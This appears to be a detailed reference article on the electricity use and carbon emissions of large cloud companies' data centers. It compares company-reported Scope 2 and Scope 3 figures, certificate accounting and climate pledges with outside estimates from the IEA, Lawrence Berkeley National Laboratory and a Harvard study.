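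Some of the electricity use that companies report is estimated. Where Microsoft lacks direct data for a data center, it estimates use from the site's capacity in megawatts. Outside researchers use the same basic method, but Microsoft knows far more about how much of that capacity it uses. Alphabet fills gaps in its data with estimates based on floor area. Neither company reports what share of its electricity total is estimated.

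Outside auditors check only part of this information. Deloitte gave limited assurance, the lighter kind of review, to Microsoft's company total for fiscal 2025, but did not review the regional totals or the list of locations. Other reviews covered Microsoft's figures for earlier years as first reported, but not its later revisions. Ernst & Young also gave Alphabet limited assurance. The schedule it reviewed includes total energy use but has no separate line for electricity or for data centers, so the review does not cover the 42 TWh figure or its growth rate.

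Errors of a few percent would not change the overall trend. If Microsoft's true electricity use in fiscal 2020 was 5% higher than it now reports, its average growth since then would be about 27% a year instead of 28%.

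## What cloud companies report about their emissions

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report yearly emissions from their purchased electricity totaling about 55 million metric tons by the location-based method and about 9 million by the market-based method. Both totals cover the same electricity, but only the market-based method credits the companies for the clean power they have bought.

| Scope 2 emissions, million tons | Period | Location-based | Market-based | Location-based ÷ market-based |
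|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 | 5.8 |
| Google | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 5.4 |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 4.4 |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 | about 4,400 |

Microsoft publishes both market-based and location-based emissions figures in its main data tables, and Meta publishes both in its *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). Ernst & Young's review of Alphabet gives both for Google. Amazon's sustainability report lists only the market-based figure. The location-based figure, which is almost six times as high, appears in a footnote to Ernst & Young's review of Amazon's emissions.

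Amazon's reported location-based emissions rose by 39% in two years, from 15.67 million tons in 2023 to 21.82 million tons in 2025. Amazon does not publish its electricity use, but it can be roughly estimated from these emissions. The grids that supply Microsoft and Google emitted an average of 325 and 348 grams per kWh, respectively. At those rates, Amazon's 2025 emissions would correspond to 63 to 67 TWh, including electricity for its warehouses and shops. This assumes that Amazon's grids emit about as much per kWh as the other two companies' grids. If they emit more, Amazon's electricity use would be lower than estimated.

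Microsoft reports 0.17 million tons of Scope 1 emissions, Alphabet 0.09 million and Meta 0.05 million. Amazon reports 15.4 million, mostly from fuel for its vans, trucks and planes. Emissions from gas plants that a company runs beside its data centers would also count as Scope 1, and renewable electricity certificates cannot reduce that total.

### Cleaner grids and Microsoft's rising emissions

Microsoft publishes six years of comparable figures, which make it the best case for separating the causes of the increase.

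| Microsoft, fiscal year | Location-based Scope 2, million tons | Carbon per kWh, grams | Market-based Scope 2, million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.33 | 402 | 0.46 |
| 2021 | 5.01 | 368 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | 6.38 | 352 | 0.29 |
| 2023 | 8.08 | 343 | 0.39 |
| 2024 | 9.96 | 334 | 0.26 |
| 2025 | 12.03 | 325 | 2.71 |

The third column is location-based emissions divided by electricity use. From fiscal 2020 to 2025, the identity from the start of this reference works out as follows:

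3.44 (electricity) × 0.81 (carbon per kWh) ≈ 2.78 (location-based emissions)

Cleaner grids therefore offset only a small part of the growth in electricity use. If carbon per kWh had stayed at its 2020 level, Microsoft's location-based emissions would have reached 14.9 million tons in fiscal 2025 instead of 12.0 million. The decline in carbon per kWh has also slowed, from 8% in fiscal 2021 to less than 3% in each of the last three years, while electricity use grew by 24% or more.

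Microsoft's carbon per kWh varies widely by region. It fell from about 400 grams in 2020 to about 250 in 2025 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and from about 360 to about 300 in North America. In Asia it was still about 570 grams in 2025, so each new data center there adds roughly twice as much to location-based emissions as one of the same size in Europe.

Meta's figures follow the same pattern. From 2020 to 2024, its electricity use grew by a factor of 2.57, carbon per kWh fell by 15%, and location-based emissions grew by a factor of 2.2.

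### Why Microsoft's market-based figure rose tenfold

Microsoft's market-based emissions from electricity fell by 43% from fiscal 2020 to 2024, then increased tenfold in fiscal 2025 because the company changed which certificates it counted. Its location-based emissions rose by 16 to 27% every year, including 21% in fiscal 2025.

From fiscal 2022 to 2024, Microsoft matched all of its electricity use with renewable power, partly by buying what it calls spot certificates. These are unbundled certificates bought under short agreements, with all deliveries completed within two years. They typically come from existing wind farms, solar farms or dams that would run whether or not anyone bought the certificates. Microsoft stopped using them in February 2025 and left them out of its figures for all of fiscal 2025, which began in July 2024.

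Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) calls such certificates "non-additional", meaning that buying them does not add clean power to the grid. The company says it would rather spend the money on projects that do, even though its reported emissions rise in the near term.

Spot certificates must have covered at least 22% of Microsoft's electricity in fiscal 2024, or about 6.6 TWh. Microsoft does not report how many it used, but long-term contracts, on-site generation and the renewable power already in the grid covered the other 78%. Without the certificates, its market-based emissions that year would have been far above the 0.26 million tons it reported.

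The change also affected the figure that most news coverage used. Day (2026) reported in *Microsoft's emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* that the company's total emissions rose from 16 million to 20 million tons. Those figures follow Microsoft's own criteria, which give it credit for items such as aviation fuel certificates. By the standard rules, the total rose from 16.7 million to 21.1 million tons, or 27%. Market-based Scope 2 emissions account for 2.4 million tons of that increase, and if they had not changed, the total would have risen by about 12%.

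Microsoft's total for fiscal 2025 is 30.4 million tons with location-based Scope 2, up 80% from 2020. Purchased electricity makes up 40% of that total, compared with 13% under the market-based method. Suppliers account for most of Microsoft's emissions under either method, as is commonly said of cloud companies, but their share looks much larger under the market-based one.

### How a company can be 100% renewable and still report emissions

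Microsoft reports that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy in fiscal 2025, when its market-based emissions were 2.7 million tons. Google and Amazon also report 100% matching and millions of tons of market-based emissions. Companies can report both because they calculate the percentage globally, while a renewable energy certificate reduces market-based Scope 2 emissions only in the market where the company uses the electricity.

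Alphabet's figures show the difference most clearly. To reach 100%, it adds 33.0 TWh from its contracts to 10.6 TWh of renewable power that was already in the grids it uses. In places where it cannot buy much clean power, it makes up the shortfall by buying a surplus elsewhere. Ernst & Young's review also breaks the figures down by region:

| Google, 2025 | Electricity, TWh | Renewable power allocated to the region, TWh | Share | Market-based Scope 2, million tons |
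|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 32.2 | 29.0 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 6.3 | 6.0 | 95% | 0.13 |
| Latin America | 0.6 | 0.5 | 82% | 0.01 |
| Asia Pacific | 4.5 | 0.7 | 15% | 1.88 |
| World | 43.6 | 36.2 | 83% | 2.82 |

Asia Pacific accounts for 10% of Google's electricity use but two thirds of its market-based emissions. Asia accounts for 15% of Microsoft's electricity use and three quarters of its market-based emissions. Many Asian countries limit how companies can buy power directly from wind and solar farms, so contracts for such power are scarce there.

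Microsoft's contracts and on-site generation matched 34.5 of the 37.0 TWh it used in fiscal 2025. If all 2.7 million tons of its market-based emissions came from the remaining 2.5 TWh, generating that electricity would have emitted nearly 1,100 grams per kWh, more than a typical coal plant emits. There was probably a similar mismatch here, with some of the matched power coming from markets where it could not reduce the reported emissions.

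Amazon uses much the same formula as Alphabet. It also buys unbundled certificates when its wind and solar projects produce less than forecast, according to the notes to Ernst & Young's review of Amazon's 100% figure. Amazon does not disclose how many it buys, so readers cannot tell how much its figures depend on these certificates, which Microsoft has given up.

Meta goes furthest, reporting zero market-based emissions from electricity at every data center it owns. Its data center in Sarpy County, Nebraska, used 1.26 TWh in 2024 on a grid that emitted about 420 grams per kWh, which made its location-based emissions 529,000 tons. Its data center in Luleå, Sweden, used 0.47 TWh on a grid that emitted about 11 grams per kWh, and its location-based emissions were 5,300 tons. The market-based figure is zero for both sites, although the Nebraska grid is almost 40 times as carbon-intensive as the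 Swedish one.

### Emissions from making chips, servers and buildings

Certificates for a company's own electricity do nothing about embodied emissions, most of which companies report in the Scope 3 category called capital goods.

| Capital goods, million tons | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (fiscal years) | 3.43 | 4.79 | 6.29 | 9.04 |
| Amazon | | 10.39 | 11.82 | 16.96 |
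| Meta | 2.52 | 5.35 | 5.52 | |
| Google | | | | 8.98 |

Google's figure includes a small amount from customers' use of its devices, because Alphabet reports the two together to protect business secrets. Meta changed its method in 2022, so part of the doubling since 2020 may come from better counting.

Microsoft's capital goods emissions rose by 44% in fiscal 2025, almost twice as fast as its electricity use. One reason is that the GHG Protocol's rules assign all the emissions from making a server or building to the year the company acquires it. If a company buys servers whose manufacture emitted 6 million tons and runs them for six years, it reports all 6 million tons in the first year and none in the next five. Capital goods emissions therefore rise sharply during a construction boom, before the new buildings reach their full electricity use, and would fall quickly if construction slowed.

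The same effect appears at Google, whose total emissions rose by 18% in 2025, the largest yearly increase it has reported. Axios attributes most of the rise to the manufacture of AI hardware.

Amazon's numbers are harder to interpret because its capital goods also include warehouses, delivery vans and other equipment for its retail business, and its report does not separate out data centers. Still, emissions from capital goods grew by 43% in 2025, while emissions from the vehicles and buildings that Amazon runs itself grew by 2%. Capital goods accounted for 5.1 million of the 11.3 million tons that Amazon added to its total that year. In *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*, McDonnell (2026) reports that Kara Hurst, Amazon's chief sustainability officer, attributes the company's growing footprint to data center construction and expects the effect to last for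 years.

Companies can reduce embodied emissions by choosing different materials, but the savings so far are small. In 2025 Amazon built 33 data centers with lower-carbon steel and 39 with lower-carbon concrete. These and other materials, including timber, avoided 195,000 tons of emissions across its data centers and warehouses, about 1% of its capital goods emissions. Emissions from chips and servers are harder to cut because most come from suppliers' factories, many of them in Asian countries that still burn a lot of coal and gas. Microsoft is lobbying for easier access to clean power in the parts of Asia where its hardware suppliers operate.

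### Google's two Scope 3 totals

Google's Scope 3 emissions in 2025 were 15.9 million tons under the GHG Protocol's standard rules and 11.6 million under what the company calls its "ambition-based" boundary. Google uses the smaller total to measure progress toward its climate goal. To calculate that total, Google leaves out some sources that it considers peripheral to its business and applies its own rules about which certificates count.

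The gap of 4.3 million tons is larger than Alphabet's reported emissions from purchased goods and services, its second-largest Scope 3 category. A company can reasonably set a target for the emissions it has the most power to change. But comparing Google's ambition-based total with another company's standard total understates Google's Scope 3 emissions by about a quarter.

Adding Scopes 1 and 2 gives three possible totals for Google in 2025:

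| Method | Total emissions, million tons |
|---|---|
| Ambition-based Scope 3, market-based Scope 2 | 14.5 |
| Standard Scope 3, market-based Scope 2 | 18.8 |
| Standard Scope 3, location-based Scope 2 | 31.2 |

The 18% increase for 2025 refers to the first of these. Microsoft's own criteria make less difference, lowering its fiscal 2025 total by 4%, from 21.1 million to 20.3 million tons. Meta also applies certificates to parts of its Scope 3 emissions. Its 2024 total was 8.2 million tons with all certificates and contracts counted and 15.6 million without them.

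### The dispute over yearly matching

Companies defend yearly matching mainly by arguing that their contracts get new clean power plants built. Wind and solar developers usually borrow much of the cost of construction, and banks lend more readily when a large company has promised to buy the output for 10 or 20 years. Brandt reports that Google contracted for eight times as much clean energy in 2025 as in 2019. Microsoft's long-term contracts and on-site generation matched at least 11 TWh more in fiscal 2025 than the year before, more than the growth in its electricity use.

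Critics object to the claims companies base on these purchases. Sugerman, of the campaign group Kairos Fellowship, told Computer Weekly that Google's claims of progress "are coming up short". For 2024, Google reported that emissions from its data centers' energy use had fallen by 12% while their electricity use had risen by 27%. Together, these figures imply that carbon per kWh fell by 31% in one year. No large grid becomes cleaner that quickly, so nearly all of that fall must have come from contracts.

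The same thing happened in 2025. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports that Google's Scope 1 and market-based Scope 2 emissions fell 2% while its electricity use rose 37%. If the grids that supply Google became cleaner at the same rate as those that supply Microsoft, Google's location-based emissions rose by about a third.

Critics object that yearly totals let surplus solar power at noon offset gas or coal power at midnight. They also object that companies in the United States can count renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the country, so a wind farm in Texas can cover a data center in Virginia even though the Texas grid has only weak links to the rest of the country. In both cases, a company can report low emissions while the plants that supply its data centers burn more fuel.

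Hourly matching within the same region would remove both problems. Since 2020, Google has aimed to run on carbon-free electricity every hour, everywhere it operates. In 2025 it began using "granular certificates", which record the hour when electricity was generated. According to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, these certificates are meant to encourage investment in energy storage and in plants that can run at any hour, such as geothermal and nuclear plants.

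Amazon prefers a different reform. It co-founded the Emissions First Partnership, a coalition that wants accounting rules to reward purchases by how much they cut emissions, wherever the plants are. A hypothetical choice shows why the two camps disagree. A company's data center uses 1 TWh a year at a steady rate, and the company can afford one of two contracts:

| | Distant solar farm | Local geothermal plant |
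|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 1 TWh | 0.6 TWh |
| Power it replaces | Coal, 900 g per kWh | Gas, 400 g per kWh |
| Emissions avoided if the contract gets the plant built | 900,000 tons | 240,000 tons |
| Matched by the year, anywhere in the country | 100% | 60% |
| Matched by the hour, in the same region | 0% | 60% |

If the solar farm would not be built without the contract, it avoids nearly four times as many emissions as the geothermal plant, and hourly matching would push the company toward the worse choice. If the developer would have built the solar farm anyway, the contract avoids no emissions, even though it lets the company report zero. The geothermal plant might also have been built without the contract, but this is less likely because new geothermal power usually costs more than solar and needs a committed buyer.

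Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often corporate contracts cause plants to be built, which probably varies by market. Where wind and solar are already the cheapest new power and grid connections are the bottleneck, one more buyer may add little new capacity. Company reports don't show how often contracts lead to new plants, because they include all contracted plants, even any that would exist without the contracts. Microsoft, for example, estimates that its fiscal 2025 emissions would have been 34 million tons instead of 20 million without clean electricity and three other measures. The difference between its two Scope 2 totals is 9.3 million tons, so most of the estimated saving probably depends on the assumption that each contracted kWh cancels one from the grid.

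### Where the rules stand

The GHG Protocol has not yet decided whether to require hourly matching. In July 2026 Argus Media expected the final standard in 2027 (*GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms*, 2026), but publication is now planned for late 2028. Companies will therefore probably report their 2026 and 2027 emissions under today's rules.

Hourly figures may appear sooner through the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets standards for corporate climate targets and checks companies against them. The SBTi completed a new version of its main standard in June 2026 after two years of difficult negotiations (Holder, 2026, *'We think this is the sweet spot'*). The new version will require large energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026) in *New climate standards could expose gaps in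 corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

Disclosing the hourly share is a weaker requirement than the GHG Protocol's original proposal, because a company could keep reporting a low market-based total alongside it. But a company that advertises 100% renewable electricity might have to publish a much lower figure next to that claim. Holder (2026), in *Could new SBTi standards force corporates to overhaul their clean power claims?*, expects the guidance to affect how companies talk about their climate work. The SBTi's standards apply only to companies that seek its approval for their targets.

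### Climate pledges

All four companies made their main climate pledges between 2019 and 2021, before the AI boom, and all four now emit far more than they did then. The totals below use the market-based method for Scope 2 and each company's preferred rules for Scope 3. These choices generally give the lowest figures.

| Company | Pledge | Early total, million tons | Latest total, million tons | Change |
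|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Carbon negative by 2030 | 12.9 (fiscal 2020) | 20.3 (fiscal 2025) | +58% |
| Google | Net zero by 2030 | about 8.0 (2019) | 14.5 (2025) | +81% |
| Meta | Net zero by 2030 | 5.1 (2020) | 8.2 (2024) | +60% |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 51.2 (2019) | 80.9 (2025) | +58% |

"Net zero" means a company cuts its emissions and removes as much carbon from the air as it still emits. "Carbon negative" means it removes more than it emits.

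Google's goal includes halving its emissions from the 2019 level, according to ESG Dive. To reach that level, about 4 million tons, Google would have to cut its 2025 emissions by 72% in five years. The company now says the goal is "getting harder" to reach, and Brandt says it was "intentionally aspirational" from the start.

Microsoft's pledge does not specify how much of it must be met through carbon removal, so the company could in principle meet it by buying enough removal. In 2025 Microsoft added 29 removal projects, which it expects to supply more than 45 million tons over the next three decades. That averages about 1.5 million tons a year, or about 7% of its current emissions. Earlier contracts will supply additional removal, but at today's level of emissions Microsoft would need over 20 million tons every year.

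Meta's emissions had already moved away from its targets before their latest increase. The company aims to keep its Scope 3 emissions in 2031 no higher than in 2021, but by 2024 they were 41% higher. It also aims to cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% over the same period, or about 24,000 tons on the market-based figures it uses for its operations. Its location-based Scope 2 emissions rose by 2.9 million tons from 2021 to 2024, more than 100 times the planned cut, but none of that increase would count toward the target.

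Meta's emissions rose another 45% in 2025, according to *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026). That would bring them to about 12 million tons, based on the 2024 total in the table. Meta is considering a later net-zero date because its AI business has grown beyond the forecasts it used to set its pledges, according to *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026).

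Amazon has given itself ten more years than the others to meet its emissions target. It emphasizes its emissions per dollar of revenue, which have fallen by 38% since 2019, and describes this as "decoupling growth from emissions". But revenue grew by 156% over the same period, so total emissions still rose by more than half. Emissions per dollar also rose by 3% in 2025, the first increase since Amazon began tracking them.

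## What outside researchers estimate

Outside researchers estimate that data centers used 485 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2025 and 192 TWh in the United States in 2024. These estimates include operators that don't publish their electricity use, but researchers rarely have meter readings, so they have to assume the equipment's average power draw.

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Electricity |
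|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centers, worldwide | 2025 | 485 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues | All data centers, United States | 2024 | 192 TWh |
| Guidi and colleagues | 403 hyperscale sites, United States | May 2024 to April 2025 | 82 TWh (68 to 99) |

### World and national totals

The IEA estimates that data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Total electricity demand grew by only 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In the five years to 2024, data centers' use grew by 12% a year, which implies about 235 TWh in 2019. That is fairly consistent with Masanet and colleagues' estimate of 205 TWh for 2018, at the end of the flat period.

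The IEA gives no margin of error for past years, but it says that even today's consumption is substantially uncertain. Other estimates give some idea of how uncertain. Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* cites a United Nations University estimate of 448 TWh, which is 8% below the IEA's figure if it is also for 2025.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory publishes the longest series of estimates for the United States. The 2024 edition runs through 2023, and the 2026 update adds 2024 and revises some earlier years. Neither includes cryptocurrency mining.

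| Year | US data centers, TWh |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | about 60 a year |
| 2018 | 76 |
| 2023 | 176, later revised to about 168 |
| 2024 | 192 |
| 2025 | about 234 (partly projected) |

Shehabi and colleagues date the end of the flat period to 2017, when the total number of servers began to rise and servers with GPUs became numerous enough to matter. Electricity use grew by an average of 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023. Smith and colleagues estimate growth of 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. They lowered the 2023 figure mainly because market analysts had cut their count of GPUs shipped, and because AI servers that answer requests seem to be less busy than the laboratory had assumed. Comparing the new 2024 figure with the old 2023 figure therefore understates growth in 2024, giving 9% instead of 14%.

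The IEA's figures imply that US data centers used about 185 TWh in 2024, within 4% of Smith and colleagues' estimate, and that Chinese data centers used about 103 TWh. The close US match is weaker evidence than it looks because both groups start from server shipments, and Smith and colleagues describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with their own. A mistake in the shipment data could therefore push both totals in the same direction. Estimates for 2023 from consultancies, banks and an electricity research institute vary more, from roughly 150 to 200 TWh.

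### How shipments become terawatt-hours

Smith and colleagues first work out how many machines are running:

Servers in use = last year's servers in use + shipments − retirements

They assume that each type of server retires after a fixed number of years, five for servers with accelerators. They then turn machines into electricity:

Electricity = servers in use × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

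The model repeats this for each type of server and adds storage and network equipment. Utilization and idle power determine the average, and both are hard to observe from outside.

A hypothetical fleet shows how much these assumptions matter. If 20,000 AI servers ship every year and last five years, 100,000 are in use. Each draws 10 kilowatts when fully busy and 2 when idle. Training uses 35% of the servers at 80% utilization, and inference uses the other 65% at 20%. Overall utilization is then 41%, and average power is 5.28 kilowatts per server. With a PUE of 1.145, which is Smith and colleagues' estimate for AI facilities in 2024, the fleet uses 5.3 TWh a year.

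| Assumption changed | Electricity | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 TWh | |
| Inference servers are 40% utilized | 6.3 TWh | +20% |
| Inference servers are 30% utilized, and idle power is 3 kW | 6.3 TWh | +20% |
| Idle power is 5 kW | 7.1 TWh | +34% |
| Servers last four years | 4.2 TWh | −20% |

Each of these alternatives is plausible. The laboratory's 2024 edition assumed 40% utilization for inference. Smith and colleagues cut that by at least half after talking to industry experts, but they had no measurements to confirm the new figure. They tested the second alternative as a sensitivity case. The 5-kilowatt figure matches what some experts suspect happens in commercial data centers, although a hardware architect at a large chip maker supported the lower figure.

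Server lifetime matters less in practice than in the example, because shipments are growing. If shipments doubled every year, the oldest of five yearly batches would be 3% of the machines in use, so retiring it early would save little. Smith and colleagues cite reports that some AI chips last one to three years and others more than five.

The number of chips is uncertain too. Market analysts usually estimate chip makers' revenue and divide it by an average price. By this method, more than seven million accelerators shipped in 2024. About 73% were GPUs and the rest were custom chips such as Google's TPUs. The analysts have only a worldwide figure for custom chips, and Smith and colleagues assign all of them to the United States, even though Google also rents out TPUs in Europe and Asia. If a fifth of the custom chips went abroad, their model would overcount that year's US accelerator shipments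 by nearly 6%.

### How much of the electricity goes to AI

AI probably used between a fifth and a third of data centers' electricity in 2024. No company publishes figures that would confirm this share, but two lines of evidence give similar estimates.

One way to estimate AI's electricity use is to count servers. According to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an anonymous online guide, the laboratory's 2024 report estimated that AI servers used about 2 TWh in 2017 and 40 TWh in 2023. The 2023 figure would be 23% of that year's US data center total, before adding cooling and other overhead. For 2024, Smith and colleagues estimate that 4.2 million of the country's 30.9 million servers had accelerators. Those with custom chips drew 950 watts on average. Servers with eight GPUs draw much more, so a reasonable average for all 4.2 million is 1 to 1.5 kilowatts. At that average, they would have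 used 37 to 55 TWh, or 42 to 63 TWh with overhead, which is 22 to 33% of the US data center total.

The IEA's growth rates provide a second way to estimate the share of data center electricity used by AI-focused data centers. Worldwide, electricity use in 2025 grew by 50% at AI-focused data centers and by 17% at all data centers combined. If use at the other data centers did not change, the AI-focused ones accounted for 34% of the total in 2024 and 44% in 2025. If use at the others grew by 9%, the yearly rate the IEA projects for conventional servers, the shares were about 20% and 25%. The lower estimates are more likely because ordinary computing is still expanding. In the United States, for example, the number of servers without accelerators rose from about 16 million in 2018 to nearly 27 million in 2024.

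The two methods count slightly different things. Many accelerators are in data centers that mostly do other work, and AI-focused sites also contain ordinary processors and storage. Some AI runs on servers without accelerators, which the 4.2 million figure excludes.

Even at the top of the range, AI explains only part of the growth since the flat period. US data centers used about 116 TWh more in 2024 than in 2018. Servers with accelerators, which hardly existed in 2018, account for at most 42 to 63 TWh of that increase, or 36 to 54%. Most of the rest came from conventional servers and their cooling. AI's share of the growth since 2024 is probably larger, because AI-focused sites are growing much faster than other data centers.

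### Counting buildings instead of servers

Guidi and colleagues, a team led from Harvard, used a list of 675 US hyperscale sites instead of shipment data. They bought the list from Baxtel, a company that tracks data centers, then matched the addresses to building outlines on OpenStreetMap, a public map, and checked the buildings in aerial and satellite images. They could confirm the size of 403 sites. Baxtel listed the electrical capacity of all but six of these, and the team estimated the rest from floor area, climate and grid region. Leaving those six out changes the total by only 1%.

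The researchers then multiplied each site's capacity by the hours in a year and an assumed average load. Capacity includes cooling, so they did not adjust separately for PUE, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the assumed load.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, a February 2026 preprint by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, estimated electricity use at 93.7 TWh, assuming a load of 66.3% of capacity. That percentage came from estimates for servers. A whole building runs further below its limit than the servers inside it, because operators size its electrical equipment for the hottest days and add a margin for faults and future growth. In a second version in June, the team lowered the central load to 58%, which gives 82 TWh, with a range from 68 TWh at 48% to 99 TWh at 70%. A separate check based on local climates gave a load of 59% assuming a 30%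 safety margin, or 64% assuming a 20% margin.

The final study came out in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 with the same range. Its central figure is 82 TWh, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026). Kobie's *US hyperscale data centers use more energy than Denmark* (2026) puts the number of US data centers at around 5,000. The 403 sites are therefore about 8% of the country's data centers, but they use roughly 43% of the electricity in Smith and colleagues' total. Virginia has 142 of the sites, which use about 21 TWh, and those in Oregon, Ohio and Iowa together use about 27 TWh.

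The team could not confirm 272 of the 675 sites. If those were as big on average as the others, all 675 would use about 137 TWh. The IEA's figures suggest 111 to 120 TWh for all US hyperscale sites, depending on whether the total for US data centers is taken as 185 TWh or the rounder 200 TWh that Guidi and colleagues use. So the unconfirmed sites are probably smaller than average, or some of them were not yet running. Other researchers can't easily check, because the team published its code but its contract with Baxtel prevents it from publishing the list of sites.

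### Why the Harvard emissions estimate nearly halved

*The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026), an account by one of the researchers, gives the study's published results. The study's electricity figures hardly changed between June and November, but its emissions figure fell by more than 40%.

| | February preprint | June preprint | Published study |
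|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, TWh | 94 | 82 | 82 |
| CO2, million tons | more than 52 | 45 (37 to 54) | 25.7 (21 to 31) |
| CO2 per kWh, grams | about 560 | 545 | about 313 |
| Compared with the US average | 52% higher | 48% higher | about 15% lower |
| Share of demand on grids dirtier than average | | 90% | about 25% |

Dividing the published emissions of hyperscale data centers by 82 TWh gives 313 grams per kWh, below the US average of about 370. This contradicts the claim in the preprints that these data centers run on much dirtier electricity than the country as a whole.

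The mix of fuels does not explain the change. In both the June preprint and the published study, about 38% of the electricity came from gas and 15% from coal. A coal plant typically emits around 1,000 grams per kWh and a gas plant around 400, so this mix should give roughly:

0.15 × 1,000 + 0.38 × 400 ≈ 300 grams per kWh

That is close to the published figure. For the preprint's 545 grams to be right, the fossil plants would have had to emit about 1,000 grams per kWh on average, which would mean nearly all of them burned coal.

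The most likely cause is that the preprints applied an emission rate for fuel-burning plants to all of the electricity. In the methods section of the June version, Guidi and colleagues describe their rate for PJM, the grid that serves Virginia, as a "combustion" intensity. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which supplied the power plant data, uses that term for emissions divided by the output of plants that burn fuel, leaving out nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power. If a data center gets 40% of its power from those excluded sources, applying the combustion rate to all of its electricity counts that 40% as fossil power. About 60% of PJM's power came from fossil fuels, so a combustion rate of 535 grams would equal about 320 grams for the whole mix.

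A correction of this kind would also explain why the share of demand on dirtier-than-average grids fell from 90% to a quarter. PJM, which supplies 46% of the electricity in the study, is well above the national average at 535 grams but below it at 320.

Emissions per unit of electricity still vary widely by location. Dominici reports that they were more than twice as high in Wyoming as in Oregon. But the published figures suggest that hyperscale data centers' power has become cleaner over time. An earlier study cited by Guidi and colleagues estimated that US hyperscale sites used 22.85 TWh of electricity and were responsible for 10.5 million tons of emissions in 2018, or about 460 grams per kWh. Since then, electricity use has grown to about 3.6 times that level and emissions to about 2.4 times. These ratios are rough because the two studies used different lists of buildings.

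At 313 grams of emissions per kWh, the 42 to 63 TWh that US servers with accelerators used in 2024 would have caused 13 to 20 million tons of emissions. In *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025) project a higher range of 24 to 44 million tons a year, but for the servers that companies could install between 2024 and 2030.

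All the Harvard figures are averages. Guidi and colleagues assume that a plant producing 10% of a region's power supplies 10% of what its data centers use. This divides existing emissions fairly, but it does not identify which plants ran more because a data center opened.

### How the estimates compare with company reports

Company reports and outside estimates agree on the overall scale. Microsoft and Google together used about 65 TWh in 2024. Amazon and Meta used an estimated 70 to 75 TWh more, based on dividing their location-based emissions by the emission rates of Microsoft's and Google's grids. Amazon's 2024 emissions were interpolated from 2023 and 2025. The four companies' total of 136 to 141 TWh is about a third of the IEA's 2024 estimate for all data centers worldwide, a plausible share given that thousands of other companies run data centers.

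The Harvard study can be compared with the US part of that total. North America accounts for 56% of Microsoft's electricity use and 74% of Google's. If the combined share for all four companies is between those figures, they used 76 to 104 TWh there, close to the study's 68 to 99 TWh. The match is partly luck, because the companies' figures include offices, warehouses and leased space, while the study includes other operators and leaves out the 272 unconfirmed sites. The comparison is still useful because the Harvard team deliberately did not use company sustainability reports.

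Wyoming allows a closer check of the work by Guidi and colleagues, who found two hyperscale sites there and estimated their electricity use at 1.2 TWh. Microsoft reports that its data centers in Cheyenne, the state capital, used more than 1 TWh over nearly the same twelve months.

The large companies' growth rates overstate growth in the whole industry. In their latest reporting years, electricity use rose by almost 39% at Google's data centers and by 24% at Microsoft, compared with the IEA's figure of 17% for all data centers. If the four large companies use a third of the total and their use grew by about 27%, 12% growth elsewhere would produce the IEA's figure.

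Microsoft's location-based emissions in North America work out to about 300 grams per kWh, which is also close to the Harvard team's published figure of 313. The team's June preprint had put it at 545.

The Harvard study's estimate conflicts mainly with the companies' market-based emissions. The four companies report about 9 million tons for all their purchased electricity worldwide, roughly a third of what the study attributes to 403 sites in the United States. The study counts clean-power contracts only if someone can verify that the power was generated when the data center used it, which the companies' annual accounts do not require.

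## Efficiency of chips, servers and cooling since 2020

Hyperscale data centers have become more efficient since 2020 mainly because their computing equipment has improved. Google reports that its data centers did over six times as much computing per unit of electricity in 2024 as in 2019. Over the same period, its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, fell from 1.10 to 1.09. That accounts for only about 1% more computing per kWh. Equipment gains are much harder to check than PUE, though, because each company chooses its own unit of computing and many chip comparisons use theoretical top speeds.

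### Cooling and power conversion

Google compares its PUE with the average from a yearly survey of data center operators by the Uptime Institute.

| Year | Google | Uptime survey average |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.10 | 1.59 |
| 2021 | 1.10 | 1.57 |
| 2022 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| 2023 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| 2024 | 1.09 | 1.56 |
| 2025 | 1.09 | 1.54 |

The first row comes from Google's *Environmental Report 2021* (2021) and the last from Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society*. The survey average has fallen by only 0.05 in five years, but this probably understates how much individual buildings have improved. In *Our 2024 Environmental Report*, Gomes and Brandt (2024) cite the Uptime Institute's explanation that the survey now includes more data centers in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, which tend to be smaller and in warmer places. Smaller size and warmer climates both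 increase the electricity needed for cooling.

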